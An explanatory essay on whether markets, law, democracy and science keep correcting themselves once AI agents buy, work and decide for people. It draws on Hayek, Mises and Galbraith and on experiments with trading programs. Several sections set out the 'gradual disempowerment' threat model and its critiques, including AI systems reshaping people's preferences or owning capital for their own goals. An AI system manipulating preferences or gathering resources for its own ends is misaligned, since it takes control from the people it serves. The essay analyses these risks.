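# Human participants as the source of corrective feedback in markets, law, democracy and science

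## What is a self-correcting order, and what do people contribute to it?

Markets, common law, democracies and scientific communities correct many of their mistakes without anyone directing them. A company that makes things few people want loses money and shrinks. Voters vote out a government whose policies have hurt them, and a researcher whose result nobody else can reproduce loses the argument, though sometimes only after decades. Social theorists call these arrangements spontaneous orders, which are lasting patterns of coordination that nobody designed and that arise from many people acting separately under shared rules.

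The signals behind these corrections have so far come from people, who buy, sue, vote and test. AI systems are starting to do some of this on people's behalf, which raises two worries that are easily confused. One is that correction stops when people no longer send the signals. The other is that correction continues, perhaps faster, but towards ends that people did not choose. A reason to believe one often doesn't support the other.

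### Order that nobody designed

The best-known wording of the idea comes from the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He was arguing against the habit of crediting whole constitutions to founders such as Romulus and Lycurgus, whose supposed inventions he thought were probably practices already in use.

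The economist Friedrich Hayek built a social theory on that remark. His *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, whose first volume appeared in 1973, distinguishes made orders from grown ones. In a made order, such as an army's line of battle, someone assigns each element its place, and the arrangement serves that person's purpose. A grown order forms because each element responds to its own surroundings in some regular way. It has no purpose of its own, though the people inside it can use it for theirs. Butler's guide to the book, *Hayek's Law, Legislation and Liberty* (2026), gives the example of a footpath. People crossing a field take the easiest line, later walkers prefer the grass that earlier ones flattened, and a path appears that nobody set out to make.

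The elements in this definition need not be human. Hayek's examples include crystals and the iron filings that line up around a magnet, and he remarks that the elements need not know the rules they follow. Trading programs could form a spontaneous order in his sense, just as traders do. An order can also fit the definition and be bad. diZerega (2025), in *Developing Hayekian Insights on Social Science*, points out that the American South before the Civil War had a free market in human beings. Calling a change in an order a correction requires a view of what counts as a mistake in it.

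### Prices and dispersed knowledge

The classic account of how such an order adjusts comes from the dispute among economists over whether a planning board could run an economy as well as a market does. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that nobody ever has in one place all the information about resources, techniques and preferences that a planner would need to calculate the best use of resources. Much of this information consists of temporary local facts known to the people on the spot, such as that a machine is idle, a steamer is about to leave half empty, or a warehouse holds stock that could cover an interruption in supply. Statistics omit these facts because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision at hand.

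Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. A few buyers know what has happened, look for tin elsewhere and bid up its price. A maker of food cans on another continent has heard about neither event, but sees the higher price and switches some production to another material. That raises demand for the substitute, so its other users economise too, and then so do the users of whatever replaces the substitute. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin. Hardly any of them know why, and it makes no difference to them which event made tin scarcer.

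*Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge* describes a price as both a message about scarcity and an incentive to act on it. A can maker who ignores the price of tin spends more to make each can than competitors do.

Hayek's argument describes a mechanism but offers no measurements, and he thought this was unavoidable. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002, translated from a 1968 lecture) argues that competition is worth having only where nobody knows the answer beforehand, which means that nobody can check how much of the answer competition has found. The only available test is to compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not, and Hayek thought history strongly favored those that do. That comparison is evidence against a central office that tries to gather all the facts, but it has little bearing on whether the can maker's purchasing department needs a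 human.

### The four parts of corrective feedback

Corrective feedback is a signal that something has gone wrong, together with a consequence that makes someone change what they are doing. Hayek took the related term "negative feedback" from cybernetics, the study, begun in the 1940s, of control and communication in machines and organisms. Lewis (2016), in *Purposeful behaviour, Expectations, and the Mirage of Social Justice*, explains negative feedback using the example of a thermostat. Someone sets a target temperature. When a sensor detects that the room is colder than the target, the device selects the right response and turns on the heating. The feedback is negative because the response counteracts the deviation from the target.

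The thermostat shows how the two worries about AI differ. If someone cuts the wire to the sensor, the thermostat can no longer correct the temperature. If a stranger turns the dial, the heating works as well as before, but the room settles at a temperature that the people in it did not want.

A thermostat responds to a signal because it is wired to, but people can understand a signal and do nothing about it. A social order therefore also needs a way to leave people worse off if they ignore the signal. Self-correction in a social order has four parts: an error, a signal, someone who must respond, and a consequence for not responding.

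| Order | Error | Signal | Who must respond | Consequence for not responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | A product costs more to make than buyers will pay | Falling sales, losses | Managers and owners | Bankruptcy or takeover |
| Common law | Someone's conduct, or an old rule, defeats expectations that people could reasonably hold | A lawsuit or an appeal | The losing party; judges | Damages or an injunction; reversal by a higher court |
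| Democracy | A policy does harm or strikes voters as unfair | Votes, with protest and petitions between elections | Legislators and ministers | Loss of office |
| Science | A claim conflicts with the evidence | A failed prediction or replication | Researchers who rely on the claim | Rejected papers, lost standing |

diZerega supplies cases for three of the rows. Kodak dominated photographic film for most of the twentieth century and filed for bankruptcy in 2012. The United States wrote the prohibition of alcohol into its constitution and later repealed it. In the 1920s the geologist Harlen Bretz concluded that enormous floods had shaped the landscape of eastern Washington, and his colleagues rejected the idea because they assumed that only causes still at work today could explain the land. Decades later they accepted it and gave him their society's highest medal. Science can afford to be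 that slow. A market has less time to spare, as diZerega notes, because people need the food and medicine that it supplies.

Each correction also hurt somebody. In Hayek's view, the market brings people's plans into line with one another by disappointing some of them.

Feedback can also add to a deviation instead of correcting it, which is called positive feedback. Lewis reports that the economist Ulrich Witt criticized Hayek for leaving this possibility out. Elisabeth Krecké, writing in Cosmos + Taxis' *Symposium on William N. Butos and Thomas J. McQuade's Hayekian Systems* (2025), describes an example, though she does not use the term. During the euro crisis, investors sold Greek government debt because they feared it was risky. The selling drove up the market interest rate on the debt, rating agencies issued warnings, and the warnings made the original fear come true.

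Krecké also describes what happens when the fourth part is missing. After the crash of 2008, the American authorities used public money to rescue hundreds of large banks that had helped to cause it. Everyone could see the losses, but taxpayers bore much of the cost. She agrees with the economists William Butos and Thomas McQuade that banks would keep themselves stable without central control if the law protected property and contracts. This claim is harder to accept, since the United States had a severe banking panic in 1907, before it had the Federal Reserve. Barry (1982) observes that even Hayek never regarded a social order as completely self-correcting and that he kept a role for government in enforcing its rules.

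### The dispute over common law

diZerega would strike common law from the table. Common law is the body of rules that courts in England, the United States and some other countries build up by deciding disputes, with each court following earlier decisions. He puts it in a broad class of complex adaptive systems, along with language, culture and ecosystems. In all of these a coherent pattern arises from independent actions and persists even when every component changes.

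He treats spontaneous orders as a special case within that class. Their participants pursue their own projects under explicit procedural rules that apply equally to everyone and that anyone can in principle use. The rules generate a simple, standardised signal that helps people see whether their projects are succeeding. Markets have prices, democracies have votes, and science has impersonal tests of evidence such as measurement, prediction and experiment. Language has no comparable signal, since speakers have no tally to show them that a word has failed.

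He leaves common law out for several reasons. Anyone may in principle do scientific research, but only judges take part in discovering the law. Courts have also coerced people they did not admit as equals, and for a long time they treated slavery as lawful. Finally, common law has no equivalent of a price or a vote.

In Hayek's account, a judge steps in when someone's conduct has disturbed an order that nobody made. The judge asks what the parties could reasonably have expected from established practice, and must ignore what the ruler would prefer or what would be expedient. Many such decisions produce a body of rules without an author, and Hayek calls the judge "an institution of a spontaneous order". Zywicki and Sanders, in an essay comparing Hayek with the American judge Richard Posner, present common law as the best example of law as a spontaneous order. Cato Unbound (2009) opened a debate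 on the subject by tracing the robustness of common law to the same source as that of markets and language, though its lead essayist, Timothy Sandefur, doubted how far the concept applies to law.

diZerega is right that the signals differ. A judgment runs to pages of reasoning that two lawyers may read in two ways, whereas two buyers can hardly disagree about what the price is. His point about judges is weaker. Judges cannot go looking for cases. They rule on the disputes that people bring to them, so litigants send the signal even though they do not write the answer.

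The two men agree more about the faults of judge-made law than their definitions suggest. Hayek compares the development of case law to a one-way street because courts often cannot turn back when earlier decisions prove to have undesirable implications. He adds that judges once came almost exclusively from the class of masters and landlords, and that the law on servants and tenants long reflected that class's views. In such cases he wanted legislation to correct the law, so the correction would come from a different order.

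Hayek's broader usage is more helpful for asking who sends the signals, because common law has all four parts of corrective feedback. diZerega's criterion still matters once software takes part. A program can read a price or place a bid with very little understanding of the world, but it would have to understand a good deal more to bring a sensible lawsuit.

### Knowledge, standards and stakes

People may supply an order with local knowledge, with its standard of success, and with a stake in the outcome.

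The can maker's local knowledge might include which customers would put up with a different can. A tenant knows that the roof leaks, and a laboratory technician knows that an instrument gives odd readings on damp days. Some of this knowledge is impossible to write down in advance. In his 1968 lecture, Hayek described it as largely an ability to detect certain conditions, which people can use effectively only when they learn from the market what others want and how urgently.

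An order's standard of success determines what counts as an error, and so what correction moves towards, like the setting on a thermostat. In a market, buyers are supposed to set this standard. Economists call this consumer sovereignty, the idea that buyers' choices ultimately decide what an economy produces. Hayek wrote of ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know", and he saw it as an advantage that the market serves its participants' many conflicting aims instead of one official ranking.

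diZerega complicates this picture. The rules of an order favour some values over others, whatever the participants happen to care about. His example is Working Assets, a fund that screened its investments on social grounds. Its investment banker advised that a stock market listing would by itself raise the value of the company's shares by 30 per cent. The owners turned the listing down, because they did not want Wall Street's financial calculations to override their other aims. So the standard has two sources. The rules determine the measure, such as profit or votes, and the participants' choices determine what does well on it. If people withdrew their choices, the measure could go on working without them. diZerega expects something of the kind in finance, where he foresees software making important investment decisions with virtually no human element left and people prospering to the degree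 that they serve the process. That is a fear about the ends of correction. He does not predict that the market will stop correcting.

A stake is what a participant personally gains or loses by a choice. Hayek held that the central problem was to find inducements that lead people to do useful things without being told. Stakes vary widely between orders. A litigant may lose a house, while a single voter almost never changes the result of an election and so risks little by voting carelessly. A dissatisfied customer can leave or complain, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice, and both take some effort.

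### Agents and principals

A shopper buying groceries supplies all of these at once: she knows what is in the cupboard, decides what she would like to eat, and pays. When software does the shopping, they can come from different sources.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, negotiating or filing, for a person or organisation, called its principal. The principal delegates by letting the agent choose within limits the principal sets. For example, a household, as principal, might tell an agent to keep the kitchen stocked for at most £100 a week and to buy no meat, but let it pick the shop, the products and the day. A program that only recommends a shopping list is an adviser, because the household still places the order.

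People delegated to brokers and solicitors long before AI, but those agents have their own fees, reputations and licences at stake. When an AI agent acts for someone, the money at risk is that person's, and the local knowledge may come from either of them. A household knows who is coming to dinner, and its agent may have compared every shop in town.

Who supplies the standard depends on how much the principal has delegated. If the household orders a particular coffee whenever its price falls below £5, the household has made the choice and the software only carries it out. If the instruction is to buy whatever coffee is best, the agent has to decide what "best" means, and its answer may reflect the preferences of the company that trained it more than those of the people who will drink the coffee. The shop receives the same money either way, so its sales figures don't show who supplied the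 standard.

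## Why would correction depend on human choices?

The claim that markets need human buyers is older than AI. The economist William Hutt coined the term "consumer sovereignty" in the 1930s. His Austrian contemporary Ludwig von Mises compared the economy to a ship with entrepreneurs at the helm, but wrote, in a passage quoted by Mises Wire, that "The captain is the consumer."

Mises's *Human Action* (1949) treats every purchase as a vote, and argues that it works better than a political vote. People who vote for the losing candidate get nothing, but buyers with minority tastes still get what they pay for. For example, publishers print lyric poetry as well as detective stories, and bakers bake for people on special diets. His essay *Economic Freedom* explains that owners obey buyers because capital keeps passing from owners who serve buyers badly to those who serve them better.

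Buyers can correct producers without understanding production. A shopper who doesn't know how bread is made still disciplines a baker by buying elsewhere. But this depends on the baker's money ultimately coming from people who buy for their own purposes, a condition that AI puts in doubt.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The fullest statement of the doubt is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues released in January 2025 and later published at a machine-learning conference. They argue that people could lose control of their economies, states and cultures without any AI system trying to seize power. Most earlier writing about catastrophic risk from AI was about a sudden takeover.

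On one account, these systems serve people for two reasons. People explicitly push them in directions they like by voting and buying. People also influence them implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought. A mine owner who cares only about profit still needs miners who are healthy and willing to go underground, so some of the revenue goes to pay and safety even if no customer asks about either.

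The argument then runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they could not run without them.
2. AI will come to do most of the work better or more cheaply.
3. Managers, officials and artists who keep people involved will lose out to rivals who do not.
4. People whom nobody needs lose income and bargaining power, so their purchases and votes count for less.
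5. The systems keep growing, but their growth no longer requires that people do well.
6. Lost influence in one area makes it harder to repair the damage in another. Companies that have replaced their workers, for instance, can spend the savings on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who criticises the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), finds part of this persuasive. He agrees that competition between cultures has so far favoured ways of life that keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. Once human labour stops mattering, a culture could be terrible for its members and still compete successfully with others.

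### Wages, spending and what firms make

Household spending makes up nearly 70 per cent of American GDP, and labour receives about 60 per cent of the country's income. Most households get most of their money from work, so a firm that wants a share of their spending has to make food, cars or films that wage earners like.

If AI did most of the work, less money would reach people as pay, and more of the spending could come from firms buying equipment, electricity and computing power from one another. Producers would serve these firms as readily as they now serve households. A landowner who used to sell to housebuilders would sell to data centre companies, and everyone could still see from the price who was willing to pay most for the land.

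The two figures don't have to fall together, and much of the later dispute depends on this. If dividends or public benefits replaced the lost pay, households would still do most of the buying, though perhaps not the same households. Restrepo (2025), analysing an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work, finds that labour's share of income converges to zero while wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do a person's work, which could be a good income or a miserable one. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that wages can rise in a competitive economy while labour's share falls. It also warns of trouble for democratic governments if workers own little of the capital.

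Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people control a shrinking share of the economy but may live better than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, objected that groups often lose relative power when economies grow. The aristocracy lost relative power during the industrial revolution, and hardly anyone now regrets it.

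His example fairly answers the view that relative decline is bad in itself. It is less relevant to absolute decline, because the aristocrats lost ground to other people and mostly kept their houses. Whether a small share is enough to live on depends on what stays scarce. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, notes that a tiny fraction of a huge economy buys little if growth is mostly in online services while food remains limited and other users bid for the same resources. He points to the role of biofuels in famines.

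Firms might keep laying off workers who are also their customers, even if they notice sales falling, because rivals bear much of the loss. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this problem. If a worker costs £100 and AI does the same task for £30, the firm saves £70 by automating. Suppose the dismissed worker makes up 30 per cent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining £70 on the industry's products. The industry then loses £35 in sales. If ten similar firms share the market, the firm that automated bears only £3.50 of that loss, and its rivals bear the rest.

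Each further task is harder to automate than the one before. A firm acting alone keeps automating until the extra difficulty costs it £66.50 per task, but the firms would earn the most together if they all stopped at £35. In the model, *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* the lost sales, *N* the number of firms and *k* the rate at which the difficulty rises. Each firm automates a fraction (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while the fraction that would maximise their joint earnings is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. With these figures, ten firms automate nearly twice that fraction, provided that some tasks remain too hard to automate.

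A monopolist would not automate too much, because it would bear the whole loss itself. More competition makes excessive automation worse, the opposite of what Mises's argument would suggest. Universal basic income and taxes on profits don't change the incentive to automate. Of the remedies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on each automated task corrects that incentive.

The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's goods, which exaggerates the loss, but the gap remains when the two economists relax this assumption. Workers still spend their pay as they like, and every firm can see what is happening to sales. Correction fails because the consequence falls on firms other than those that caused it. So a market may not correct itself even when people send the signals.

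### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is the fear that correction would stop without people. In a market, prices would then stop reflecting scarcity and bad firms would survive. The weak claim is that correction would continue, but towards other ends.

Pueyo's paper contains an early and unusually pure version of the weak claim. Pueyo assumes that the firms that retain the most earnings grow fastest and crowd out the others. Retained earnings are what is left of the value of a firm's output after wages, payments to owners and lenders, wear on equipment, and taxes. Selection therefore works against wages, dividends and taxes, all of which benefit people outside the firm. In the limit, the remaining firms buy almost entirely from one another to expand, and Pueyo remarks that this demand "would serve no purpose". Even then, a firm that wasted energy would lose to one that did not.

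He reaches that result by assuming that governments hardly interfere and technology has hardly any limits. The thought experiment doesn't indicate how likely such an economy is, but it shows that a market can weed out inefficient firms very effectively without doing anyone any good.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends only on the weak claim. They expect AI to pursue whatever the existing incentives reward, and to do so more powerfully than people have. The strong claim would undermine their argument, which requires AI to be good at business. If firms run without people stopped correcting their mistakes, they would make worse goods at higher cost and lose business to firms that had kept people on, so competition would bring the people back.

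Experiments on markets made up entirely of programs test the strong claim, and even a very good result would not refute the weak one. A well-functioning market of AI agents would therefore not reassure someone persuaded by the paper.

### Do producers create the wants they satisfy?

The weak claim assumes that people were setting the standard in the first place. The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith doubted this in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He argued that in a rich country firms use advertising and salesmanship to create many of the wants they then satisfy, which he called the dependence effect. Lipton's *The Mythology of Affluence* quotes his test for whether a want is urgent, which is that it must be "original with himself", meaning with the person who has it. If wants fail the test, firms have been helping to set the standard for decades, and a buyer's choice is weak evidence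 that society needed the product.

Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He accepted Galbraith's premise and extended it, saying that innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn all the others from those around them. But he argued that this doesn't make learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before they existed, but Hayek did not think this made his taste for Jane Austen less valuable.

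Hayek also accused Galbraith of treating influence as control. Every producer tries to sway buyers, but their efforts are uncoordinated and conflicting, and the buyer still chooses among the offers. Even someone who heard from only one producer would see what other people bought and how they liked it. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, and this concession matters more now than it did in 1961.

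Hayek had the stronger argument about novels. But how far advertising influences people is a factual question, and Hayek offered no measurements. Milton Friedman later rejected Galbraith's wider account of industry because he thought the evidence contradicted it. Pueyo, on the other side, cites an economic model by Benedetto Molinari and Francesco Turino in which advertising leads people to consume more, work longer hours and earn lower wages.

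Hayek's defence depends on there being many rival influences, none with much hold over any one buyer. A company whose assistant advises the same person about groceries, holidays and politics might have much more hold over that person than a billboard does. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), an essay on economists' assumptions about advanced AI, Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable systems to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. The parents can usually change what she wants, sometimes by manipulation but often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. Societies protect children from some of this by law, and Kulveit suspects that adults may come to need similar protection. One commenter on the essay partly agreed, but pointed out that liberal societies already restrict addictive products without ceasing to be liberal.

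So far, there is stronger evidence that AI changes people's language than that it changes what they want. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites studies in which people's language became more like that of the models, but acknowledges that AI agents' power to reshape preferences is "only poorly understood". It argues that if agents do reshape preferences, a system that satisfies people's choices is shaping those people as much as serving them.

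*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle notice that they are losing income or votes, but would experience a change in culture as a change of mind, and so would have no reason to start a boycott. This argument is hard to refute because contented customers count as evidence for it and angry ones hardly count against it. Hayek could also answer that all culture shapes people's tastes without their consent. To answer that objection, a critic has to show that a few suppliers can choose which tastes people acquire, and that those tastes make people worse off.

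### Some buyers have always counted for more

Even where people's wants are their own, markets weight them by money. Mises admitted this: "The rich cast more votes than the poorer citizens." His defence was that the inequality results from earlier voting, because people get rich by giving buyers what they want. That is fairly convincing for someone who built a chain of popular shops, but much less so for an heir, or for a family that owns land a king once took from somebody else.

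The defence is also awkward to rely on today because it could apply to AI systems. If the law let them own property, and some served buyers better than any human business did, then by Mises's reasoning they would have earned their votes. Kulveit observes that if AI systems owned capital and spent it on their own goals, economists should probably count that spending as consumption. Purchasing power could then move from people to AI systems as satisfied customers bought from them, without anyone breaking the rules of the market.

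Unequal spending weakens the contrast between markets serving people in the past and serving something else in the future. A poor family's need for a flat may already count for less than a rich family's wish for a second home. It would be new, however, for a large amount of spending to reflect no person's wants.

### If people own the machines

Davidson thinks such a block is unlikely to form. He agrees that people would stop earning wages, but some would still own the capital, and AI could manage their investments for them. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, the ease of making more of them would drive those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax whatever was left. He expects wealth to become extremely concentrated in the hands of some people, and guesses that all people losing power is about ten times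 less likely, provided that AI systems do what their operators intend.

Davidson called his notes very rough, but the outcome he describes should be considered alongside the strong and weak claims. Correction would continue and still aim at what people want, but those people would be a small group of owners, and most of humanity might find that no better.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a legal entity called the A-corp for AI agents, considers the objection that A-corps would come to control much of the economy. It answers that the returns from automation have to go somewhere and that governments can tax them. It adds that taxes may discourage AI systems less than they discourage people, who can choose leisure instead. People would also keep the vote. Correction would then depend on politics rather than markets, so this answer reassures only those who expect elections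 to keep working when states do not need their citizens' taxes.

Kulveit answers that a property right is often a row in a database, worth something only while a state is able and willing to enforce it. Economic models that assume secure property therefore also make large assumptions about who holds power. Defenders of the paper add that money can be collected in someone's name without that person controlling it. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects revenue for His Majesty, who does not decide how it is spent. Sceptics reply that English kings lost their powers through a process that included a civil war and the execution of Charles I, so it was not a gradual change that nobody noticed.

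David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people would go from being essential producers to "meddlesome parasites". Pueyo had used the same comparison, arguing that competition would favour firms that pay nothing out to households. The comparison proves less than it seems to, because shareholders already live on the profits of companies they do nothing to run, and that arrangement has lasted because the law protects it.

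Still, Pueyo has found a weakness in Davidson's argument. Davidson says an owner can keep up with the competition by letting AI make as much money as possible without supervision. An owner who reinvests all the profit may well keep up, but buys nothing and so tells producers nothing about what people want. Owners who spend their profits do give producers that information, but their firms grow more slowly. How much this matters depends on how fierce the competition is, and neither side has an estimate.

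Jedlička (2026) makes a different criticism, from sociology, in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how others used them. He expects fear of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology itself does. He presents his historical parallels as illustrations, and they can't show that resistance would succeed.

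The criticism is partly unfair, because the paper's summary for lay readers does address why people would not notice and stop the process. According to the summary, economic pressure spreads into politics and culture and weakens the means of resistance there. That is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but Jedlička is right that it doesn't explain what happens when people resist anyway. Some forms of resistance would lose their force during the process, such as strikes, which work only if the employer needs the strikers. Others might not, such as riots, because people can riot whether or not anyone wants to hire them.

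## Can a market correct itself with no people in it?

Researchers have been building markets out of trading programs since the 1980s, so there is direct evidence on the strong claim that correction would stop without people. The builders of these markets usually know the best possible outcome in advance and can measure how close the traders come to it, a check that Hayek argued nobody can make on competition in ordinary markets.

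### Traders that bid at random

The best-known test, reported in Gode and Sunder's *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), replaced human traders with programs that named prices at random. The programs traded in a continuous double auction, in which buyers can outbid one another and sellers can undercut one another at any time. When a bid meets or exceeds an asking price, those two traders make a deal at whichever price was offered first, and all other offers lapse.

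Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the set-up, which had twelve traders. The experimenters gave each buyer a value for each unit and each seller a cost, so a buyer with a value of 120 who paid 90 made a profit of 30. The programs picked whole numbers from 1 to 200 with equal probability, regardless of what had happened before. In one version they could name any price in that range, even one that lost them money. In the other, a constraint stopped buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from asking less than their cost. Graduate business students traded in the same kind of market for comparison.

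Gode and Sunder judged the markets by allocative efficiency, which is the traders' total gain divided by the largest total gain they could have made. Suppose three buyers value a unit at 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers have costs of 2, 5 and 9. The total gain is largest, at 11, when the buyers at 10 and 8 get the units that cost 2 and 5. If the buyer at 4 buys the cheapest unit first, that trade gains only 2. The buyer at 10 can still gain 5 by trading with the seller at 5, but the buyer at 8 is left with only the seller at 9 and can't trade without a loss. The total gain is then 7, and the efficiency is 7/11, or 64 per cent. Prices don't affect this figure, because a higher price only moves some of the gain from the buyer to the seller.

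Markets of programs that could not trade at a loss captured about 99 per cent of the available gains, close to what the students achieved, even though the programs learned nothing and had no strategy. Without that constraint, markets of programs captured about 90 per cent at best.

This happens because a constrained buyer with a value of 150 sometimes bids 140, while one with a value of 40 never can, so the buyers who value the goods most tend to hold the best bid. Similarly, sellers with low costs tend to hold the best offer. Ladley reports that Gode and Sunder later varied the rules one at a time and found that several other rules also helped. For example, repeated chances to trade left fewer profitable deals unmade.

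### What the constraint does

In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, the economists Gjerstad and Shachat argue that the rules of the auction alone produce neither stable prices nor an efficient outcome, contrary to the usual reading of this result.

Their first objection is that prices in the simulations never settle. They found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random programs and 1.70 for people. Prices tend to vary less towards the end of a period, but they vary as widely at the start of the next period as they did at the start of the last. The goods reached the right buyers, but a maker of food cans watching such a market would struggle to tell from the price whether tin had become scarcer, which is the kind of information Hayek expected prices to convey.

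Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, also found that when supply and demand are lopsided, even the average price can be far from equilibrium, the price at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. When they gave each program a target profit margin that it adjusted in response to other traders' offers and deals, prices came much closer to those in human markets. A program of Gjerstad's, which estimates from recent offers how likely a given price is to be accepted, brought the standard deviation down to 1.74. Stable prices therefore require some learning, but a very simple program can do it.

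The second objection concerns the constraint, which Gode and Sunder described as a budget rule that the market imposes. Unlike an ordinary budget, which limits a buyer to the money she has, this rule stops her from bidding more than the goods are worth to her. No auctioneer could enforce that without knowing her private valuation. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the constraint is part of the traders' own behavior. They refuse any deal that would leave them worse off, which economists call individual rationality. Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter had already proved in 1975 that random proposals of this kind lead, under fairly weak conditions, to an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing.

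Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004), in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, extended the result to an economy with two goods and again concluded that market structure guided the outcome. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* suggests that each side is partly right. It removes the rule that all other offers lapse after every deal, which had given the random programs many fresh tries. Without that rule, avoiding trades at a loss is no longer enough to make the market efficient, and learning helps a great deal.

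Gjerstad and Shachat are right about the constraint, but this does little to support the strong claim. A program can refuse a losing deal by comparing the price with a buyer's value or a seller's cost, but the experimenters assigned every value and cost. A program would pay up to 120 for a unit because someone had typed in 120. If the experimenters had swapped two buyers' values, the goods would have gone to the other buyer and the market would have been just as efficient.

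Like the programs, the students got their wants from the experiment. They wanted the nameless commodity only because they earned a profit for buying it cheaply. The comparison between students and programs therefore tests whether people are needed to carry out trades, but not whether they are needed to want things.

### Programs that go bankrupt

Gode and Sunder's market allocates goods but has no way to remove a bad trader, so a program that did poorly yesterday trades the same way today. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Eric Baum built a system in which poor performance had consequences, and called it the Hayek machine. He built on John Holland's "bucket brigade" scheme from the 1980s, in which simple rules bid for the chance to act and pay the rules that acted before them.

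The version in Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, works as follows:

1. Each program examines the current state of a problem and bids for the right to act on it.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and carries out its actions.
3. It keeps any reward that the problem pays out, and receives the next winner's bid.
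4. Programs that grow rich create altered copies of themselves. The system deletes any program whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

A program can earn money without ever finishing a problem, by leaving it in a state that other programs will pay to take over. One test problem was to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks between three other stacks, and only a complete copy earned a reward. The system started from random code and evolved a population of a thousand or more programs that divided the work. A few removed misplaced blocks, most added correct ones, and some specialised in declaring the job finished.

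In the best run, the economy solved almost 90 per cent of problems with stacks of 200 blocks, while competing methods failed beyond about eight. Baum and Durdanovic had supplied a function that counted the correct blocks, and without it the economy managed stacks of about 50. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber had less success when they rebuilt a later version of the machine in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Theirs typically got stuck at stacks of five blocks. When they installed Baum and Durdanovic's finished solution by hand, it worked, but their own economy never discovered it. They wrote that "making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art". So an economy of programs can correct itself, but only under some settings.

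### Economy of Minds

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, revived the idea with language models. All the agents in a society run on the same model, and differ only in their instructions, which tell each agent when to volunteer and what to do. At each step the volunteer with the highest bid acts. If *b* is the winner's bid, *r* the reward that the task pays at that step, and *W* an agent's wealth, the accounts change like this:

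- Winner: *W* becomes *W* − *b* + *r*
- Previous winner: *W* becomes *W* + *b*

The first winner in a task has no predecessor, so it pays its bid to the house. Suppose agent A bids 2 to plan the solution to a problem, and agent B bids 5 to carry out the plan. A pays 2 to the house and receives 5 from B, so it gains 3. B pays 5 and receives 10 from the task for a correct answer, so it gains 5. If A's plan were useless, an agent that bid 5 to carry it out could not earn the bid back, so such bids would eventually stop and A would lose its income.

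Agents also pay a periodic rent, which drains the wealth of those that never do anything useful. The system deletes agents whose wealth drops below zero and replaces them with altered copies of rich agents or amended versions of failed ones. The first time a new agent volunteers, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid, which guarantees it one trial. The bid stays fixed after that.

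Although no agent ever changes its bid, bids in the population tend to rise towards what the work is worth. B's gain of 5 leaves room for an equally good newcomer that bids 6. The newcomer takes B's place and gains 4, and A now gains 4 as well. Later newcomers can bid higher still, until almost no profit is left at that step. Qi and colleagues prove a version of this. In the long run, *V* − *ε* ≤ *β* ≤ *V*, where *V* is the most that any suitable agent can expect to earn from acting in a situation, *β* is the highest bid among the agents that survive there, and *ε* is the largest amount by which a newcomer can outbid the others. The proof assumes that payoffs stay stable and that good newcomers keep arriving, which are strong assumptions for an economy outside a computer.

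The headline result, 57.0 per cent correct on a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH, is the best run of a society of planners, executors and verifiers, each limited to short outputs. The society scored 15.9 per cent before training and averaged 43.9 per cent after it. That average is below the officially reported 51.9 per cent for a single complete agent, which used the same model without those limits.

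| Task | Society's average | Society's best | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, % correct | 43.9 | 57.0 | 51.9 (single complete agent) |
| Research on company filings, % correct | 52.5 | 65.0 | 45.0 (single complete agent) |
| Open-ended science questions, % correct | 8.5 | 20.0 | 1.8 average, 5.0 best (GEA, a method in which complete agents share experience) |
| Cost of moving data between cloud regions, lower is better | 673 | 657 | 930 (OpenEvolve, a coding agent) |

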